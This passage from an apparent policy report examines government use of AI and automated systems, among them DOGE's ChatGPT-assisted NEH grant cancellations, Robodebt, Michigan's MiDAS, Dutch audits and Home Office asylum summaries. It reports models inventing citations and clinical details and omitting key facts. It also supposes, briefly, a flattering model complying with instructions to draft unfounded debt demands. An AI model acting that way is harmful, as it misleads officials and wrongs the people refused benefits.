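The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The scholarly associations have separately appealed over the NEH offices and programmes that the government closed, and the court was due to hear that appeal on 29 May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

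### How the prompt came to light

When someone challenges an American agency's decision, the agency normally gives the court an official record of what it considered. The government's first record for the 1,400 cancellations contained 27 documents, all from the NEH. They did not show who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, or that anyone had used keywords or AI.

The claimants asked for discovery, the procedure that lets each side in a lawsuit obtain documents and sworn testimony from the other. The government resisted and allegedly refused to search DOGE's records at all, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce them. She relied on the Supreme Court's census ruling about contrived reasons, because without the missing material she could not tell whether the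 agency's stated reasons were its real ones. The law on reasons helped the claimants get their evidence, though they won on other grounds.

The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. It withheld another 96 as privileged, but McMahon ordered it to hand those over too, writing "Produce the documents now" on one of the claimants' requests.

The spreadsheets preserved ChatGPT's answers beside the descriptions Fox had submitted. The emails showed that McDonald objected and then gave in. In depositions (sworn questioning before a trial), the claimants' lawyers could ask the officials whether they agreed with individual rationales. The claimants posted videos of four depositions on YouTube. McMahon first ordered them to take the videos down, then let them repost the videos because the government had not shown good cause for keeping them private.

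The claimants could establish all of this from the records that officials had made while using the model, without examining its weights or calculations. Some of those records had been lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The associations asked for sanctions over the lost messages. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but refused sanctions, because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

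If Fox had used a chat service that erased his prompts and its answers, and had kept only a list of grants to cancel, the claimants would have had much less evidence. The most severe sanctions would have required proof of what he intended when he let the records be erased.

### Citations that did not check out

The claimants in *Hennepin County v. HHS* had a much easier task. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, which Congress intended to range from encouraging abstinence to teaching about contraception. HHS rewrote its calls for grant applications to fund only programmes about abstinence and "body literacy", according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Several counties, a sex education charity and a branch of Planned Parenthood sued.

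In a ruling reported at the start of September 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends the changes while the case continues. Cooper found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and the government's evidence for them insufficient. The invitations cited public health studies that appeared not to exist or not to support HHS's claims. Of seven cited articles, two seemed to be entirely made up, and three others were not in the journals HHS named.

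Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the mistakes, and Techdirt reports no prompt, log or admission to confirm it. The inference is reasonable because language models are well known for inventing references, but a careless or dishonest employee can invent them too. The legal problem is the same either way, because a nonexistent study cannot support a policy.

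Jones and Ünel had predicted that courts would deal with AI this way, by judging the agency's document on its face. The case is closer than the NEH ruling to a decision about reasons, because Cooper considered whether HHS had adequately supported its policy. But the decision is preliminary and concerns a general policy, and a later judgment could differ. Judging a document on its face also detects only visibly bad reasons. If the model had found seven real and relevant studies to justify a policy that officials had already chosen for other reasons, checking the references would not have revealed this.

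### Canada, Colombia and Argentina

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether to examine how an official used software. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an immigration officer refused a work permit, and the applicant objected that the officer had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool for processing applications in bulk. Chinook is not a language model, although the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the material. The Federal Court dismissed the challenge. It held that a person had made the decision, and that the court's task under *Vavilov* was to decide whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not the officer had used AI.

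This approach spares the court a long argument about technology and protects applicants who were given poor reasons, but it does much less for those whose reasons were persuasive and false. A Canadian judge would have found the NEH's original record thin. If DOGE had generated a persuasive paragraph for each grant, however, a judge who looked only at the decision and the record might have found nothing wrong.

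In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge in Cartagena had breached due process by using ChatGPT. He had used it in a case about fees for an autistic child's medical treatment, and had included his questions and its answers in his judgment. The Court found no breach, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. But it warned that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and called for guidelines on its use in the courts.

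In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, annulled a man's conviction because it could not establish how much of the judgment's reasoning was the trial judge's own. The judgment still contained a chatbot's remark offering a rewritten section ready to copy and paste.

Both cases concerned judges, who usually face a stricter duty to decide personally than benefits officials do. The Colombian judge disclosed his prompts, and his ruling survived. The Argentine judge disclosed nothing, and the appeal court found out that he had used a language model only because he forgot to delete a sentence. This creates an awkward incentive, since a judge who hides such use more carefully could avoid detection.

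### What a claimant could show without discovery

McMahon's two main rulings in the NEH case came before and after discovery, which allows a rough comparison. In July 2025 the claimants had little more than the form letters, the President's orders and what officials had disclosed. DOGE had announced on X that it had cancelled the grants and that future ones would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". On this evidence, McMahon found that the claimants' free speech claim was likely to succeed.

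The cancellation letters had McDonald's name on them, and at that stage the claimants had not shown that DOGE was likely to have exceeded its powers. They won on that ground only after obtaining the emails and the testimony. They added their equal protection claims during the final round of written argument, when they had the keyword list and ChatGPT's rationales. Without discovery, a grant holder could have suspected a political motive for the cancellation, but could not have known that an official had asked ChatGPT a one-line question about the project.

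The man with the damaged spine would be in an even weaker position. No public announcement would reveal why his agency had refused him, and he would not have a thousand identical letters to compare with his own. Like the claimants against HHS, he could check the letter's references. If it cited an assessment on 3 March, he could ask for the assessor's report and see whether it existed and what it recorded. This would expose an invented fact or a misread document, but not that the official had told the model to draft a refusal before she opened the file, or that his spelling had counted against him.

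He would need the prompt for the first of these and a chance to rerun the file for the second. Few people can sue for either over a single benefit. The NEH claimants had national associations and law firms behind them, and they still got most of the documents only after eight months and a court order. An agency could spare him a lawsuit by sending him the prompt, the model's draft and the official's changes before his appeal.

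## Audits and public inquiries into government systems

Auditors and public inquiries can demand records that few people could afford to sue for over a single benefit. They can also examine thousands of decisions together to see whether a bad refusal was an isolated mistake. Two of the worst recorded failures of government systems, in Australia and Michigan, came from explicit rules simple enough to check with a calculator.

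### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only an annual total. The department's software spread that total evenly over the year and based a debt on the difference between the average and what people had reported, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* explains.

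Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for the first half of the tax year. The work then stops, and she claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Under a simplified version of the rules, she may earn A$100 a fortnight freely, and each further dollar reduces her benefit by 50 cents. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. The software calculates:

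average earnings = 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

reduction in benefit = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the software has moved half her wages into months when she had none. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme for the later inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, or for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

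The worker could clear the debt by producing payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and many people no longer had them. The department could have asked employers for the figures, but it mostly left the people it was accusing to get them. From July 2015 to November 2019, the department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

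Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging would not comply with social security law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal then rejected the method in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal to the level that would have produced a public ruling. The software kept sending the same demand to other people after individuals had successfully challenged their own debts.

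The courts took even longer. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge nothing to decide. That November, the government conceded Deanna Amato's case, and the Federal Court declared with both sides' consent that her debt was invalid because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. By then the government had announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. It later refunded what people had paid.

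The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It received more than 958,000 government documents, heard from 115 witnesses, and concluded that the way the department averaged income was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called it remarkable how little interest anyone seemed to have had in ensuring the scheme was legal. Her 57 recommendations included a body with power to monitor automated decision-making, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

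### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake and treated the resulting discrepancies as fraud. Its computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), compared people's claims with the wages employers reported for each quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job could appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, which would make a truthful claim for the last eight weeks look false.

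MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A further review covered about 28,000 cases, many of which staff had helped to decide. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human involvement may explain the lower rate, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

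In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such a case unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have claimed dishonestly, but the agency lacked adequate evidence against them.

The notices made the accusations hard to answer. A federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) how MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. The questionnaires asked whether recipients had intentionally given false information, but didn't explain why the agency suspected them. If recipients did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. They then had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to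 four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

The state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had failed to give adequate notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Of the people who did appeal, 92% had the fraud finding removed. Like Idaho's figure for budget reviews, this is not an overall error rate, because it covers only people who appealed, but it is high enough to give the agency good reason to review its rules.

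The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In July 2022, Michigan's supreme court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled the case for $20 million that autumn. Bridge Michigan reported that the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

In both places the rule was simple enough that a reviewer could prove the error with one payslip and find the other people it had harmed. But Australian officials kept using averaging for years despite legal advice and tribunal decisions against it, because nobody with the power to stop the scheme was willing to.

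A good language model, given the warehouse worker's file, would plausibly notice that her wages had stopped, and a tuned model can object to an instruction in a way that a formula cannot. But an agency could tell the model to treat the averages as correct and draft the demand, and the experiments on flattery give little reason to rely on it to resist. If it then averaged wages in some files and not in others, reviewers could not trace the problem to a single line of code.

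### Nine Dutch algorithms

The court in The Hague had to judge the SyRI fraud system without seeing its risk model. Auditors got better access two years later. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and is not a court of law, reviewed nine systems for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose systems already in use that had a large effect on people or businesses, favouring those it thought officials were most likely to be using irresponsibly.

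The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst*, sets out the questions the auditors asked. On governance, they asked whether the public body had a clear purpose for the algorithm, had reviewed its risks and had written agreements with outside suppliers. They also asked whether anyone had checked the model and its data for bias, and whether the model still reflected current law. Other questions covered privacy and IT management, such as who could change the code. Ethical principles, including fairness and explainability, were part of all these subjects.

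For each risk, the public body had to explain and document its safeguards. At least two auditors then judged how well these worked and rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. One high risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

Three of the nine algorithms passed the audit, and all three were technically simple. One matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, another exchanged data used to check benefit payments, and the third was a decision tree that helped the driving agency decide whether drivers were medically fit. The decision tree shows that a public body can automate part of a medical decision with explicit rules and keep it under control. None of the nine systems refused an application unless an official was involved.

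Six failed, mostly for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. The bodies handling state pensions, housing benefit and Covid-19 business support could not show that only authorised employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An unauthorised change to a pension rule could affect thousands of people, and without proper logs nobody could trace who had made it. Officials running the business support scheme had also never analysed the differences between what firms applied for and what they got, so they did not know whether the refusals were right.

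The police used past crime data to forecast where incidents would happen, but did not check the forecasts for bias. If officers had once patrolled some districts more heavily, the data would contain more crimes from those districts, and the forecasts could lead the police to send officers back there. The migration directorate had outsourced the algorithm it used to check whether foreign nationals were already registered, but had not settled who was responsible for what.

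The agency responsible for identity documents had the problem most like that of a public body renting a language model. A supplier had built and managed its software for judging passport photographs, and the contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features of a photograph the software used, and could not tell whether it still worked properly or rejected people of some nationalities more often. The auditors called the software a black box, although they could explain most of the other models in outline once they had access to them.

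The auditors mainly examined safeguards, so a pass did not prove that every decision was correct. They also had no power to switch off the systems. The state secretary for digitisation asked departmental experts whether the six failing systems could stay in use during repairs, and accepted their assurances that the systems could. The police and the migration directorate disputed some of the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called this reaction particularly worrying.

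Switching off an algorithm also has drawbacks. Until July 2020, the Dutch benefits office used a risk model to choose applications for manual checks. The data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Without the model, the office needed more people to find the same number of mistakes, and the auditors noted that those people could discriminate as well. Investigators had found messages in which tax officials judged the risk of fraud by nationality and appearance.

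The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) had to rely on what central government organisations reported about their own AI systems. Seventy organisations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experimental. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of the systems. They did not know whether 35% of the systems in use met expectations, and only 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. About two-thirds of the systems supported internal work such as turning speech into text, so many of these gaps may do little harm. But the organisations rated the risks of their systems themselves, and a low rating exempted them from stricter rules.

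Problems with older kinds of score have continued. In February 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported errors in the algorithms that the Dutch probation service used to assess offenders' risk of reoffending.

### Amsterdam tests a welfare model before using it widely

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures. In 2021 the city began work on Smart Check, a model that would flag welfare applications for further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, and an employee would check the applications it flagged. The city chose a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score.

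After early tests revealed bias, the city revised the model and tried the new version on live applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city abandoned the system, according to a project description from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *Trouw* and *MIT Technology Review* investigated the project in 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city responded to a public records request by giving them several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. They could therefore examine the system directly instead of inferring how it worked from individual complaints. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that officials had found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

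City officials measured the tool's effects on different groups and stopped when the results were bad, although critics can fairly say the city spent years on a tool it should never have tried on welfare applicants. Robodebt's managers carried on with a much simpler system despite overwhelming evidence against it.

One test before launch is not enough, as Smart Check also showed. The revised model looked acceptable on past cases but behaved differently with new applicants. A preference-tuned model could do the same, and its developer might replace it with a new version before the agency finished the pilot.

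### Audits of generative AI

The most detailed recent audit is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026). It examined chatbots used by provincial staff, a facial recognition service and "AI scribes", which listen to medical appointments and write up the notes. Scribes do not make decisions, but people later rely on their notes. A benefits agency could use a similar tool to record an assessor's interview. If the tool left out the man's four stops and the official trusted the note, she could reason correctly from it and still wrongly refuse him.

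Ontario's procurement agency had given all the vendors the same two simulated appointments, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditors reviewed their comments on the 20 systems that the agency approved:

- Nine systems invented information, for example by suggesting blood tests or therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
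- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures count systems with at least one such error. They do not show how often any one system makes mistakes, and two appointments are far too few to measure that. A scribe that invented something in one note out of 20 would pass both tests about 90% of the time. The vendors also produced the notes offline. They promised that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

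The systems won approval despite these errors because accuracy counted for only 20 of 530 points. A vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 159. The pass mark was 371, so a system could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and security and still pass. The responsible minister replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines from OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, had told doctors to review the notes, but the auditors found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had done so.

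The auditors had less to examine in the facial recognition service, which will check people's identities before they use government services online. The province's rules call for products that can explain their reasoning, but the ministry bought a proprietary product that did not show how it reached its decisions. The ministry relied on the vendor's tests, although the vendor described its sample of 214 people as "too small" in one of its reports.

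Ontario also had limited records of how staff used chatbots. The ministry could see that 12,000 employees had visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025, and that the approved tool, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for only about 6% of their use of generative AI websites. But it did not monitor what employees did on these sites. If an official had pasted an applicant's file into an unapproved chatbot and asked it to draft a refusal, the ministry could have seen that she had visited the site and how much data she had sent, but not what she had asked.

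Copilot's data protection feature deletes prompts and answers from the chat history after a certain time. The auditors counted this as a safeguard, and it does protect people's privacy, but it could also destroy the evidence an applicant needs for an appeal. An agency could keep a copy of the prompt and the draft in the applicant's file, under the same access rules as his medical records, and delete the rest.

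Other audits have mostly assessed whether governments are ready for AI. Twelve European audit offices published a joint report on 30 March 2026, coordinated by Israel's audit office (SAI Israel, 2026). They used more than 92 shared questions on topics such as national strategy and infrastructure (EUROSAI, *Parallel Audit on AI*, 2026). The answers can show that no one is in charge of a country's AI policy, but not whether a particular model wrongly refuses people.

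Auditors in New South Wales found incomplete AI registers at ten agencies, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. Incomplete registers limit audits because auditors cannot test systems that an agency does not know it has. Some AI systems had never gone through the state's assurance process or a cyber risk assessment, and agencies named staff use of unauthorised generative AI tools as a problem.

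### What an auditor can check

The table assumes that the agency has kept its records and that its suppliers cooperate. A bad contract can hide even the parts that would otherwise be easy to check, as happened with the passport software and Ontario's identity service.

| What to check | Coded rule | Statistical score | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Read each condition and compare it with the statute | Read the factors and their weights, if the model is simple enough | Read the prompt and published principles, which do not fully determine what the model does |
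| Inputs | Trace each fact to its source | Trace each fact, and examine the past cases used to build the model | See the file, prompt and retrieved documents, but rarely the developer's training data |
| Error rates | Compare a sample of decisions with the correct ones | Compare scores with later outcomes, separately for different groups | Compare a sample with experts' decisions, running each file several times |
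| Path to one decision | Follow the conditions that the applicant failed | Add up each factor's contribution, or estimate it in complex models | Change details and rerun the file, because the model's own explanation may be wrong |
| Version history | Compare the old and new code line by line | Compare the old and new weights and data | Compare prompts and version names, then retest, because the developer may not disclose what changed |
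| Who approved the standard | Find the official who approved the rule and the law it applies | Find who chose the outcome to predict and the cut-off score | Find who approved the prompt; the developer and its raters shaped the rest |

Robodebt would have done well on most of these rows because an auditor could have read the formula, traced the tax data and reproduced any debt. But the scheme's error rate was too high and it was unlawful. An auditor could have discovered both problems in the first month by checking a few hundred debts against payslips.

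A tuned model's error rate is also the easiest thing to audit, because the auditor does not have to understand how the model works. Suppose experienced officials reconsider a random sample of 400 refusals without seeing the model's answers, and conclude that 20 were wrong. The estimated error rate among refusals is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A department can make this kind of comparison itself, as Britain's Home Office did with its AI tools for asylum cases, although an outside auditor has less reason to choose easy files. The officials also have to agree on the right answer. They will agree more often about a distance of 50 metres than about "severe pain", and some of the apparent errors will be ordinary differences of judgement.

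The other rows matter more once the auditor has found a problem. If a system refused 10,000 people, an error rate of 5% means about 500 wrong refusals, and the sample has identified only 20 of them. If a coded rule caused the errors, the agency can search its files for everyone the rule affected, much as Michigan could look for fraud findings that relied on quarterly wages. With a tuned model, the 20 files may have nothing obvious in common. The agency could test a suspected cause, such as poor spelling, by rerunning all 10,000 files with the spelling corrected. Without a suspected cause, officials would have to reread the remaining 9,600 refusals to find the other 480 or so people.

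## Observed use: language models in British asylum decisions

Officials at Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, use two tools that run on a language model when they decide asylum claims. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions about the country a claimant has fled, and every decision-making unit had it by July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. It became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister responsible (Norris, 2026).

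Much of what has since become known about the tools comes from Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants AI banned from immigration decisions. It spent six months gathering ministers' letters, answers to MPs and replies to freedom of information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 after preference tuning. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the Home Office has publicly said only that it uses "a Large Language Model".

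### One claim, from interview to decision

Suppose a woman tells the Home Office that police in her country arrested her twice for organising opposition rallies. Halfway through the interview, she mentions that an officer later went to her sister's house and asked where she was. The official must first decide whether she probably has a political opinion, or another protected characteristic, that could lead to persecution, and whether she in fact fears it. The official must then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted if she returned. The visit to her sister matters most to this second decision, because it suggests the police are still looking for her.

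That fact could get lost before any software is involved. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), describes a two-hour interview format that more than 80% of officials thought was too short. His inspectors read files in which officials had asked applicants to limit their answers and had not properly explored important facts.

If the transcript records the visit, the summary tool may still leave it out. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and lawyers advising Open Rights Group cite research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text. In the pilot version, the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. An official who read only the summary could not tell that anything was missing.

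An error can also carry over into the second tool. If the summary describes the woman as a "supporter" of the opposition, the official may ask Asylum Policy Search how the police treat supporters. The tool could then answer accurately about people who face much less danger than organisers do.

The refusal letter might say she had not shown that the police were still interested in her. She could dispute that on appeal by citing the transcript page that records the visit. But she could not tell from the letter whether the official had found the account of the visit unconvincing or had never read it. She would not know about the summary either. Norris (2026), in a second answer titled *Asylum*, confirmed that the Home Office gives claimants no details of the tools it uses.

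### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers small pilots between May and December 2024. The summary tool went to 60 officials in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 others in each phase working without it for comparison. Officials with summaries saved an average of 23 minutes (32%) when reviewing transcripts, which implies that the task took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Officials with the policy tool saved 37 minutes per case. All these times are based on officials' own reports.

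In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before any official used it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then had a sample of decisions reviewed and found that a similar proportion passed with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has approved, but officials now use the tool without a specialist reading each summary first.

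Opponents of the tools often cite another result from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the evaluation's survey, so this probably means six officials. The small sample makes the survey's favourable results just as uncertain, including the 77% who said the summary helped them understand a case quickly. Only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information.

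The policy tool had a weaker test. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and two of the 39 people surveyed (5%) were not confident in its accuracy. The Home Office published no count of wrong answers. An official who doesn't know a country well may be confident in a mistaken answer about it.

### The checks after the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. They passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%, which leaves 19 unaccounted for. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed again, or 15% of all 203. The ministry disclosed these results in reply to a freedom of information request and did not publish an evaluation like the one for the pilot. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that both failure rates are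 "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%.

The comparison is unsound because the specialists applied different tests. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation that a summary now fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

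| | Pilot, 2024 | Checks after rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before officials used them | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Treatment of missing facts | Enough for failure | Scored, but not a ground for failure |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% still failing after a second |

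A summary that left out the visit to the sister could have failed in 2024 and passed in 2026, unless a specialist thought the omission made it useless for orientation. A clumsy but accurate summary might have passed in 2024 and failed in 2026. The Home Office's own specialists found many summaries unfit under its current test, but because the tests differ, the figures do not show that the tool has got worse. The rate of serious omissions could be higher or lower than either percentage.

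Open Rights Group says the specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated. This is an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth explains that the ministry handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months, and that the 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that. But the tool came into use only at the end of April, and 70,000 is more than the 62,171 cases that were waiting for a first decision in September 2025. The tool probably produced fewer than 70,000 summaries, which would put the share checked above 0.3%.

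If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 22% failure rate would be accurate to within about six percentage points, whether the tool had written 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The sample's small share of the total matters because officials used nearly all the other summaries unchecked. At a failure rate of 15%, even 20,000 summaries would include about 3,000 unfit ones.

In April, Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the policy tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office logs the questions officials put to the tool, so an inspector could still find out what they asked.

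### "Trained caseworkers" decide

The Home Office replied that "asylum decisions are made by trained caseworkers" and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. Its statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), adds that officials cannot use the tools in isolation and that the department monitors their performance. Norris told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

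Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group. Their objection and the minister's answer can both be correct, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. An official who reads the whole transcript carefully will still find the visit to the sister.

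The time saving makes it doubtful that all officials read so carefully, because a cut of almost a third is hard to explain if they read every page as closely as before. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes slightly too far, since people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The evaluation timed their reading but did not test what they had taken in.

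Officials also work under conditions that discourage slow reading. In the inspector's survey of July 2025, 84% of respondents said senior managers put quantity first, while 2% said they put quality first. About 42% of decision-makers left in the year to May 2025, typically after 11 months in the job. Inspectors also found evidence that some staff had gone beyond the approved tools and used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

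The same inspection contains the best argument for the tools, which is that unaided officials make many mistakes. Inspectors calculated that only 54% of sampled decisions were of satisfactory quality in the year to October 2025, when hardly any officials had the summary tool. The target was 75%. A tired official who skims 50 pages may miss the visit to the sister, which a model might include in its summary. The Home Office's evaluation did not count the important facts that officials miss with and without summaries, so it does not show whether summaries reduce these omissions.

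### The gap in Article 22C

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU regulation, has given people rights when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated processing. They can receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these rights do not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, even when AI materially influences the outcome.

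This gap affects the woman seeking asylum. An official considers her claim and signs the refusal, so Article 22C does not entitle her to learn about the summary or correct it. She could argue that an official who relied on the summary alone was not meaningfully involved, but she would need evidence of how he spent his time. The EU's SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision, does not bind British courts, and the comparison would be awkward anyway because a summary does not recommend an outcome.

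The distinction is understandable, because a human who takes part in a decision can notice mistakes and respond to objections. But it gives a claimant fewer specific rights when a human takes part, which is also when a model's influence is hardest to detect. If the Home Office let software refuse her claim without human involvement, she would have a right to be told about it.

Older data protection rights may help an asylum claimant. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (March 2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group, lawyers consider the summary personal data, so the Home Office should explain its use, let the claimant see it and correct its errors. An exemption applies where these rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the lawyers could not foresee how it would apply here. A claimant who knows about the tool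 could therefore ask for her summary now.

### Does an official have to inquire into the tool?

Under ordinary public law, the lawyers also concluded that fairness entitles claimants to know that officials are using AI and to receive the summaries, and that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not telling them. Their other conclusions are more cautious than campaigners sometimes suggest. Much of the opinion describes risks that depend on how officials use the tools, though Alsherif and Deen write that it found them "likely unlawful". The lawyers see no problem with using a summary as an aid if the official properly considers all the original material.

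If the official reads only the summary, and it omits the visit to the sister, he may have failed to take relevant evidence into account, which is a ground for judicial review. The refusal might also rest on a mistake of fact. To make either argument, the woman would have to show what the official read.

A different argument concerns what the Home Office should have found out before it adopted the tools. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 House of Lords case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock reasoned that the minister had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers, so he lacked the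 information he needed to answer the legal question before him. Since then, public bodies have had a duty to make reasonable inquiries.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, this duty covers the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How much an authority must find out should depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. The lawyers advising Open Rights Group similarly say that the Home Office should measure both asylum tools' errors, effect on decisions and risk of bias, compare the tools with alternatives, and keep monitoring them.

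The argument is sensible, because information from an unreliable instrument is weak evidence. But a claimant would find a breach hard to prove. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the court held that it is mainly for the public body to decide how much to investigate. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because more inquiries would have been desirable. Huq notes that Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts whether this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a system's reliability becomes central once officials depend on the system.

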